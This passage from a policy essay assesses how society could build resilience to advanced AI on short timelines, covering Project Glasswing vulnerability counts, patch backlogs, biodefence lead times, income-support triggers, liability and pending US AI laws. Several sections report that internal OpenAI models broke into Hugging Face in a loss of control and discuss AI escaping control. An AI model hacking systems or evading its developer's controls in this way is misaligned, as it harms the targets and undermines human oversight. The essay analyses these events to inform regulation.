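If the buffer is six months, a software company that finds a flaw in a week, writes a patch in two weeks and updates its customers over the following month has more than four months to spare. A hospital with the same flaw in an old scanner might learn about it just as quickly but need two years to replace the scanner.

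Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can extend the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that defenders start work before any model has them. Forecasting is much less burdensome than delay because nobody has to hold anything back, but it only helps if someone acts on the forecast. In 2025, Toner thought forecasts were already clear enough in one case, AI that helps novices create known pathogens, for work on defences to start.

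People can prevent or limit harm at several points, although the formula treats a defence as a single remedy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes avoidance, defence and remedy. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to reach sensitive files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), restrict access so that one deceived employee can't open the files (defence), and plant misleading documents on its servers to make what the criminal steals less valuable (remedy).

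These defences take different amounts of time to put in place, which matters a lot when time is short. A city that can't protect its electricity supplier from attack within a year may still be able to put backup generators in its hospitals and practise restarting the grid. Such measures also work against attacks that nobody foresaw.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They warn that knowing what to do is not enough. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

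Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI. She is less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI takeover, because society has a lot of experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

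### Project Glasswing

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026 by keeping its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and giving it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown software flaws on its own and write programs to exploit them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the organisations.

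In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That would make the buffer about 8 to 14 months, counted from the April launch.

Finding flaws took very little of that time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

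How fast flaws got fixed depended mostly on who was responsible for the code. Mozilla fixed all 271. Companies that scanned their own code with a weaker, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These organisations pay their engineers and can change their own code without anyone's permission.

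Much of the world's open-source software depends on volunteers, and the work went far more slowly there. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in such software. The count on 2 November was as follows.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
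| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out flaws that nobody has looked at yet, since there were only 629 patches for 5,087 reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

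The backlog is therefore a better guide than the average. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* found 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on the same dashboard in June. In the roughly 20 weeks to 2 November, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and released about 530 more patches, or about 27 a week. At that rate, they would need over three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

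This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the flaws are minor and Anthropic thinks it misses patches that maintainers release unannounced. But even if maintainers worked twice as fast, they would not finish before the buffer ends.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher about the programme and asks whether its launch was mainly marketing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 of them since September. Garrity also traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two.

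The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence for that. Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw private while the maintainer works on it. The purpose of a buffer is to fix flaws before attackers use them, so a successful programme would also produce a low number.

Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers human checking its bottleneck, so in October it launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Sending out unchecked reports moves the backlog from a wealthy company to volunteers without reducing it.

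Anthropic at first required participants to keep their findings confidential. It relaxed the rule after critics objected that secrecy could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

### Getting patches to users

Anthropic's dashboard counts the patches that maintainers release, but Anthropic notes that users may not have installed them. Installing patches is often the slowest step. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took around 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited.

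If the remaining systems keep being fixed at that pace, half are still vulnerable 55 days after a patch is released, and a quarter after 110. Suppose attackers get an equivalent model after four months. About 26% of systems would still be unprotected by then if the patch was ready in two weeks, and about 69% if it took three months.

A published patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The open model GLM-5.3 has since done something similar with Firefox. So even if only the best model could discover a flaw, a much weaker one may be able to exploit it once the patch is out. Users then have days to install the patch, however long the general buffer is.

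Anthropic is shortening its own disclosure deadlines in response. It has generally given maintainers 90 days before publishing a serious flaw, but from January 2027 its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will give them 30. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) gives two reasons for the shorter deadline: fixes are no longer limited to human speed, and a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, will also cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

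This is probably right for software that updates itself. At the pace Verizon reports, however, only about a third of vulnerable systems would have the patch after 30 days. Anthropic says it will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

### Hospitals, schools and utilities

Large software firms can find and fix flaws and install the updates within a short buffer because they control every step. But a hospital has to check that an update won't break a medical device, find a time to restart the system, and sometimes wait for the device's manufacturer. Many schools have nobody whose main job is security. Water companies run control equipment designed to last for decades.

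The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The health service knew about the weakness but had not installed the patch everywhere.

Giving these organisations a model like Mythos would help them less than it helped Mozilla, since they mostly run other people's software and can't rewrite it. They benefit when their suppliers find flaws and ship automatic updates, and Anthropic chose many suppliers for its second group of partners. They also need staff. Toner proposes a very large programme to teach operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks and help them change how they work.

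On short timelines, it makes sense to start with defences that don't depend on any single patch. Anthropic recommends basic steps such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and complete network logs. An organisation can do much of this in weeks or months. It can also keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and practise working for a few days without its network. Replacing old equipment is still worthwhile, but a government that expects transformative AI within two years shouldn't rely on it.

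### How far the attackers' tools move

The leading models also keep improving during the buffer. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. The table shows how much task length at the frontier would grow over buffers of different lengths at that rate. It also shows the growth with a doubling time of four months, because the large jumps AISI saw in April 2026 suggest that progress may now be faster.

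| Length of buffer | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Suppose the best model can complete a 10-hour task when a seven-month buffer begins. When the buffer ends, attackers get a model with that ability, but leading developers already have one that can complete 18- or 34-hour tasks. Attackers reach that level seven months later. Defenders who need a year to respond to each new generation of models will fall further behind with each one, even though no single buffer was unreasonably short.

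The problem is bigger for longer programmes, because over four years task length would double six times at the slower pace, a 64-fold increase. The trend could easily break, and a longer task isn't necessarily more harmful. But a four-year programme that aims only at the attacks possible today will almost certainly be out of date when it finishes.

Programmes that remove whole classes of weakness should last better. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. In response, the OpenSSH project released a new version of its remote login software that puts about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. Flaws in that code are now much harder to exploit, even those nobody has found yet.

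### How soon attackers could use AI in biology

There is less evidence about what attackers can already do in biology. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released their strongest models with extra biological safeguards, because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help people with little training cause biological harm. These safeguards are precautionary, and most of the tests measure what a model knows rather than what a person can do with it in a laboratory.

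In one large experiment, the research group Active Site asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In results published in February 2026, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

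This is only moderately reassuring about novices using the models of that time. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Active Site's pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models.

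If the buffer for novices still existed in mid-2025, defenders have had well over a year to use it. They have used some of that time, but not systematically.

### Biological defences and their lead times

Screening of DNA orders can start soonest. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, because it denies attackers a key material. Many large suppliers already use screening software voluntarily, so a legal duty to screen could take effect within months of a law passing.

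Incomplete coverage weakens DNA synthesis screening, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but this didn't cover other customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Screening software also needs patches. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past it. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on a fix, which caught most but not all of the redesigned sequences.

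Systems for detecting new pathogens earlier take longer to set up. Ordinary tests check for a disease that doctors already suspect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can detect pathogens nobody was looking for. Research groups and health agencies have run it at a limited number of sites, and in 2025 IFP published a proposal to expand it across the United States. The machines are already on the market, so most of the lead time is spent arranging contracts, laboratories and staff, and establishing a baseline of what normal samples contain. A national network might take one to three years to build. Unlike screening, it would give useful partial protection as soon as it covered the first few large airports and cities.

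Of the biological defences, protective equipment requires the least new technology. Respirators work against any airborne pathogen, including one no expert has anticipated, and reusable ones last for years. Governments can buy them within months in normal times, but not when every other country wants them too. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion masks. A large stockpile for essential workers is the easiest biological defence to finish in time if transformative AI arrives early, and it would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

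Vaccines are different because nobody can make the right one until the pathogen is known. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An international initiative has since set a target of 100 days from a new pathogen to a vaccine ready for use. Meeting it requires factories, trial sites and regulatory agreements to be in place beforehand. In August 2025, however, the US health department wound down about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna made.

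Even 100 days is a long time if a disease spreads quickly, so masks and early detection have to protect people until a vaccine arrives. Toner also mentions broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. Doctors could have these before an outbreak, which would remove part of the delay. Scientists have worked on both for many years, but it would be unwise to assume either will be ready by 2028.

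### Income support

Narayanan and Kapoor also count support for workers and journalists as part of resilience. Some of this support can reach people within weeks of a decision, but some would take longer than a fast AI transition.

Governments can pay people quickly if they know who the recipients are and where to send the money. In March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults, and the first ones reached bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed the law. People waited weeks or months longer if the tax authority didn't have their bank details. That same March, the British government announced a scheme to pay furloughed workers' wages, and it opened the scheme for claims a month later.

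The political decision is usually the slow part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. A parliament can avoid this delay by passing a law in advance that starts payments when a measurable event occurs. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a rule for recessions. Payments would start automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

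Suppose unemployment is steady at 4% and then rises by 0.3 points a month because firms replace staff with AI. The three-month average is 4.1% after one month, 4.3% after two and 4.6% after three, which is above the 4.5% threshold. Officials publish that figure in the fourth month, and the money could arrive a few weeks later. So people would get help about five months after the first wave of job losses, without a new vote. That is slow for someone with no savings, but much faster than if legislators only began debating help in the fourth month.

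A trigger based on unemployment might miss some of the damage. If firms stop hiring young people but keep their existing staff, the unemployment rate may hardly move at first, so a second trigger based on hiring or total wages would be sensible. A scheme financed by taxes on wages would also lose revenue just as more people claimed from it.

A dormant law costs almost nothing, and it would also be useful in an ordinary recession. Speed matters too, because early damage can become hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that major labour market disruption could cause instability harder to manage than the first stages of automation.

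### Retraining and the press

Retraining is much less promising on short timelines. Training a nurse takes around three years, and even short courses take months. A large randomised evaluation of US federal job training by the research firm Mathematica found that access to funded training had little effect on earnings after 30 months. Some programmes that train people for specific local employers have done better, but they are small and depend on employers knowing what staff they will need.

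AI makes it harder to choose a training course. If someone trains for 18 months and AI can do the job six months after they finish, they would have been better off with the money. Long courses make most sense for work that requires physical presence, such as care or electrical repairs, or if AI progresses slowly. A government can still prepare by deciding now how it would pay people's living costs while they study.

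A trustworthy press takes longest to build, because it needs experienced reporters and readers who have learned to trust them, and neither can be developed quickly once a crisis starts. Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI-generated media could mislead voters, and how politicians could then dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. Their suggested defences include records that show where a photo or video came from and, as a last resort, holding the election again. Malawi reran its disputed May 2019 election, but the new vote took place 13 months later. On short timelines, 13 months is a large part of the transition.

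A government can quickly stop existing newsrooms from closing. Canada, for example, gives qualifying news organisations a tax credit for part of their journalists' wages. Press funding is one of the few defences in this section that could do real damage if badly designed, because a press that depends on a minister's goodwill may hesitate to criticise the government. A fixed formula like Canada's is therefore safer than grants that ministers award at their discretion.

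### Which steps AI can shorten

AI can speed up some of these defences as well as the attacks. It already finds software flaws so fast that people struggle to deal with them, and it could speed up checking and fixing them too. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. The model can also translate old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors. In 2025, IFP proposed a programme to do this for critical open-source code. Translation on that scale would remove many flaws that nobody has found yet, but it used to be far too expensive.

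A maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a patch that AI wrote. If AI systems become good enough at testing each other's patches, maintainers may accept most of those patches with little review, and the three-year backlog could shrink to months. Garrity's figures and Stenberg's experience suggest this hadn't happened by November 2026.

In biology, AI may help to design antivirals, recognise unusual sequences in wastewater and plan clinical trials. But design took only a few days of the eleven months that Moderna's vaccine needed. Faster design doesn't make volunteers develop immunity sooner, and regulators still have to wait to see whether a vaccine protects people and whether side effects appear. Factories also need equipment, sterile rooms and trained staff. A government can prepare these before it knows the pathogen, and can agree with regulators in advance which trials it would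 run, but this saves time only if it starts early.

The same is true of much of the work in hospitals and utilities. AI can list every outdated device in a hospital in an afternoon and recommend what order to replace them in. The hospital then has to pay for the replacements, wait for delivery and move patients while technicians install them. Robots might eventually speed this up, but someone would have to build and deliver them first.

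Short timelines should therefore change the order in which governments act. They should start physical work with long lead times now, especially stockpiles, backup power and spare vaccine capacity. Income support needs a law and a tested payment system, but the payments themselves can wait until their trigger is met. Work that AI is rapidly making cheaper, such as searching for software flaws, needs less public money than the people who have to act on the results. For example, an open-source project with two volunteers could already use a paid maintainer to fix bugs, whichever model finds them.

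## Relying on light rules before harm occurs

Building defences takes years, and companies keep developing models in the meantime, so governments also have to decide what to require of those companies now. Supporters of resilience mostly favour light rules, which let a company decide whether to release its model. The company has to publish how it assesses and limits risk, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers. If its model causes harm, it has to pay damages under liability law. Under heavier rules, companies would need government approval before releasing a model, as makers of medicines and aircraft do for their products.

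Light rules make sense if risk comes mainly from how people use AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. About five weeks later, regulators approved circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share that moves too fast. This was an unusually favorable case for regulating after the event, because a regulator with the necessary powers already existed, exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades, and nobody died.

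OpenAI has made a similar argument using cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI resilience to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. These made driving safer without stopping people from using cars. But the US didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford's Model T went on sale. Society could tolerate learning that slowly because each accident killed only a few people.

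### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can cheaply change how it develops, but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and households have organised themselves around it, and changing the technology is slow and expensive.

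Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He recommended choosing options that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. Light rules seem to fit that advice, since a legislature can always add to them. But it has to do so in time, which means that

E + L < H,

where E is the time until the evidence convinces legislators, L the time they need to pass a law and bring it into force, and H the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

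A delay of two or three years between evidence of harm and a government's response is a nuisance if the harm is twenty years away, but it is longer than the time available if a company automates its research in 2027. Governments can get evidence sooner by requiring disclosure, and they can respond to it sooner by giving an agency the necessary powers in advance. Most current light rules require disclosure but don't grant those powers.

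### What liability presupposes

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. This works only if victims can show who caused the harm, the company can pay, and money can repair the damage.

All of this was roughly true when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its models did this, the company is rich, and nobody was hurt. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that it had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. Even in this favourable case, the state took four months to file a complaint, and a judgment could take years.

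Suppose someone uses AI to help create a pandemic. Investigators may never find out which model the attacker used, especially if it was a modified copy of an open-weight model running on a private machine. Even if they do, compensation could not undo the deaths, and no developer could pay for the damage. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the US about $16 trillion.

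These limits weaken deterrence well before any disaster. A precaution that would reduce the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by one percentage point is worth $160 billion to society. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it at most $10 billion in expected damages, or $5 billion if victims have only an even chance of proving their case. If the precaution costs $20 billion, the developer would therefore reject it, although the benefit to society is eight times the cost.

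If an AI system escapes control permanently, there may be no court left to award damages. Short timelines also make liability a weaker deterrent, because a company that expects to transform the economy by 2029 has little reason to fear a judgment in 2031.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules set in advance work better than liability when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it or may never be sued. He also thought liability works better when companies know much more about a risk than regulators do. All three conditions apply to AI, which is a good reason to use both rules and liability.

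Legislators could strengthen liability somewhat. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed letting courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for near misses while they can still afford to. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", would be an obvious candidate for such damages. Governments could also make developers buy insurance, but insurers don't cover unlimited losses. US law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps what the industry owes for an accident at roughly $16 billion.

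So far legislators have done little of this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's main AI safety law, SB 53, lost liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have made licensed auditors immune from claims over models they had audited, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote it. Immunity might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would leave them with less to lose from a careless audit. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let victims of AI hacking sue developers and operators. The bills would help most with incidents like the one in July, which existing law can already partly handle.

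### Models used only inside a company

A duty that begins when a company releases a model does not apply to unreleased models, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

California's SB 53 partly covers internal use, because large developers must publish a safety framework that also applies to models they use internally. But IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

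This gap matters much more on short timelines, when companies may keep their best models for internal research.

Regulators also lack the information forecasters most want, such as how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, how often people check the AI's research, and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. IFP says US law requires companies to publish almost none of this. METR could investigate Anthropic's speed-up only because Anthropic allowed it.

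IFP nevertheless opposes requiring companies to publish such figures, and wants legal duties to focus on how they manage risk. It hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to publish the rest. This seems too optimistic, because a company that is pulling ahead of its competitors has good reasons to withhold this information. Confidential reports to the government would avoid most of the commercial objections.

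Employees may be the only other source of information about a model that its developer never releases. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices during unrelated work that a model has got around its controls may have no protection under that law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. Congress has not yet voted on a federal whistleblower bill introduced in May 2025.

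Other federal proposals would close more of the gap. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt someone. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act would also require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. That requirement is closer to what short-timeline forecasters worry about than any duty tied to a product launch.

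### The legal calendar

The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it involves | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Includes independent audits | Audits from 2028 |
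| EU duties for high-risk uses | Risk management, testing and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Proposed, with frameworks and audits due a year after enactment |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The EU's postponement matters less for frontier models than it seems to, because the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But hospitals and employers will adopt more capable AI throughout 2027 without the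 postponed duties in force.

The federal bill is the furthest from taking effect. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a 1 December discussion in which a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. A technology lobbyist on the panel expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

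If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2027, the government would have until June 2028 to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers would have until December 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If they are right, the federal duties and Illinois's audits would begin after the development for which they were most needed. A two-year delay would hardly matter if Narayanan and Kapoor are right instead.

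### Amodei's case for binding tests

Anthropic used to support light rules, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains why the company changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law would probably have required the wrong things, so Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that companies' disclosures would help legislators write more precise rules later.

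He thinks that time has come. Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that frontier models already threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking, and he believes that biological risks may soon follow. He compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. His proposal has five main elements:

- A qualified outside body must test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
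- The government may block or deter the deployment of a model that presents unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- A government agency can do the testing, or private organisations can do it under government inspection.
- Developers must protect their model weights, regularly test their own security, and work with the government against major attackers.
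- Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei does not want stricter measures yet, though he thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. He argues that the evidence has arrived while governments can still act, which closely follows the logic of the Collingridge dilemma. His case was strongest on hacking when he wrote it, and the attack on Hugging Face a month later considerably strengthened it on loss of control. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it can afford tests that a smaller competitor might struggle to pay for.

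The proposal is weak on internal use. Automated research is one of the four risks, but the government could only stop *deployment*. If that means public release, a company could keep using a model for internal research after it failed its test. The FRONTIER Act goes further, since its emergency orders could also restrict a model's development and internal use.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. AI developers release new models every few months, so testers would have to finish within weeks and repeat much of the work for each update.

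### What early rules can get wrong

Some of the best evidence against Amodei's proposal comes from his own account of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where he writes that a fixed list of requirements has repeatedly gone wrong. Requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but a legislature usually can't rewrite a law that fast. This is a strong argument against putting technical tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against a law that requires an agency to choose the tests and revise them.

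Rules can also lock in categories that later stop making sense. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year. The new model would be equally dangerous but fall below the threshold. The bill requires officials to keep its thresholds aligned with catastrophic risk but allows them only to raise the numbers, so lowering them would require Congress to act.

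Industry groups worry most about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially hard on small businesses, and that some may leave states where compliance is too difficult. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption.

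The complaint about small firms is reasonable for rules on chatbots or age checks but hardly applies to frontier safety laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act requires published frameworks and annual audits only from developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It requires continuous outside assessment only when those figures exceed $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

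These tiers apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending figures, so a laboratory that sold nothing while it worked on superintelligence would not need a framework or an audit, however much it spent. A spending threshold on its own would fix this without affecting small businesses.

An early law can also lose political support before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before the law took effect and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Narrower laws like SB 53 have lasted better.

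### Which light rules can be tightened quickly

Incident reporting is probably the easiest light rule to strengthen, because the agency, the forms and the companies' reporting staff are already in place. California could cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face by removing the requirement of death or injury from its definition of a loss of control. It could extend whistleblower protection to all of a developer's employees with an equally short amendment.

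Even so, new rules may come too late. An ordinary Californian law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, while an urgency law can take effect immediately but needs two thirds of both houses. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for new legislation on 18 November, including safety standards, continuing oversight and ways to respond to emergencies. If legislators think short timelines are plausible, they should pass the small corrections first as an urgency law and debate the rest afterwards.

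Audits take longer to strengthen because somebody has to train the auditors and decide what they should measure. Schruers wants legislators to define what auditors should measure before requiring audits. On short timelines it would be better to start with rough audits and improve them, since auditors who have spent a year inside a company will be much more useful if the government suddenly needs an answer. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors and developers to hold financial interests in each other but lets the developer pay for the audit.

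Emergency powers are the fastest way to turn a light regime into a strict one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The expiry dates make an order much easier to undo than a licensing system, though they don't fully answer the objection that strong state powers tend to become permanent.

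The US government can already stop a model, as it showed when it made Anthropic suspend Fable and Mythos in June. It did so without a law specifying when officials may take such a step or must reverse it. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make the power more predictable, but if the procedure failed, federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds.

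Penalties have to be large enough to change a company's decision. The bill's ordinary fines reach $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, one violation fined at that rate for a year would cost about 0.7% of revenue. Violating an emergency order could cost ten times as much, and wilful violations would be a crime. Mowshowitz complains that the fines are too small in the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. He puts its maximum fine at about $20 million a day, which a company could easily afford if the alternative were to stop serving its model. He also notes that the Act's revenue test uses past revenue, so a new model would not be covered on its first and most dangerous day.

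His main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it depends so much on one appointed official, an under secretary of commerce. If that person doesn't want to enforce the law, it will have little effect. State attorneys general who opt in could also seek penalties, according to Trahan's office, but the under secretary would still write many of the rules they enforced.

### Pre-emption and moratoria

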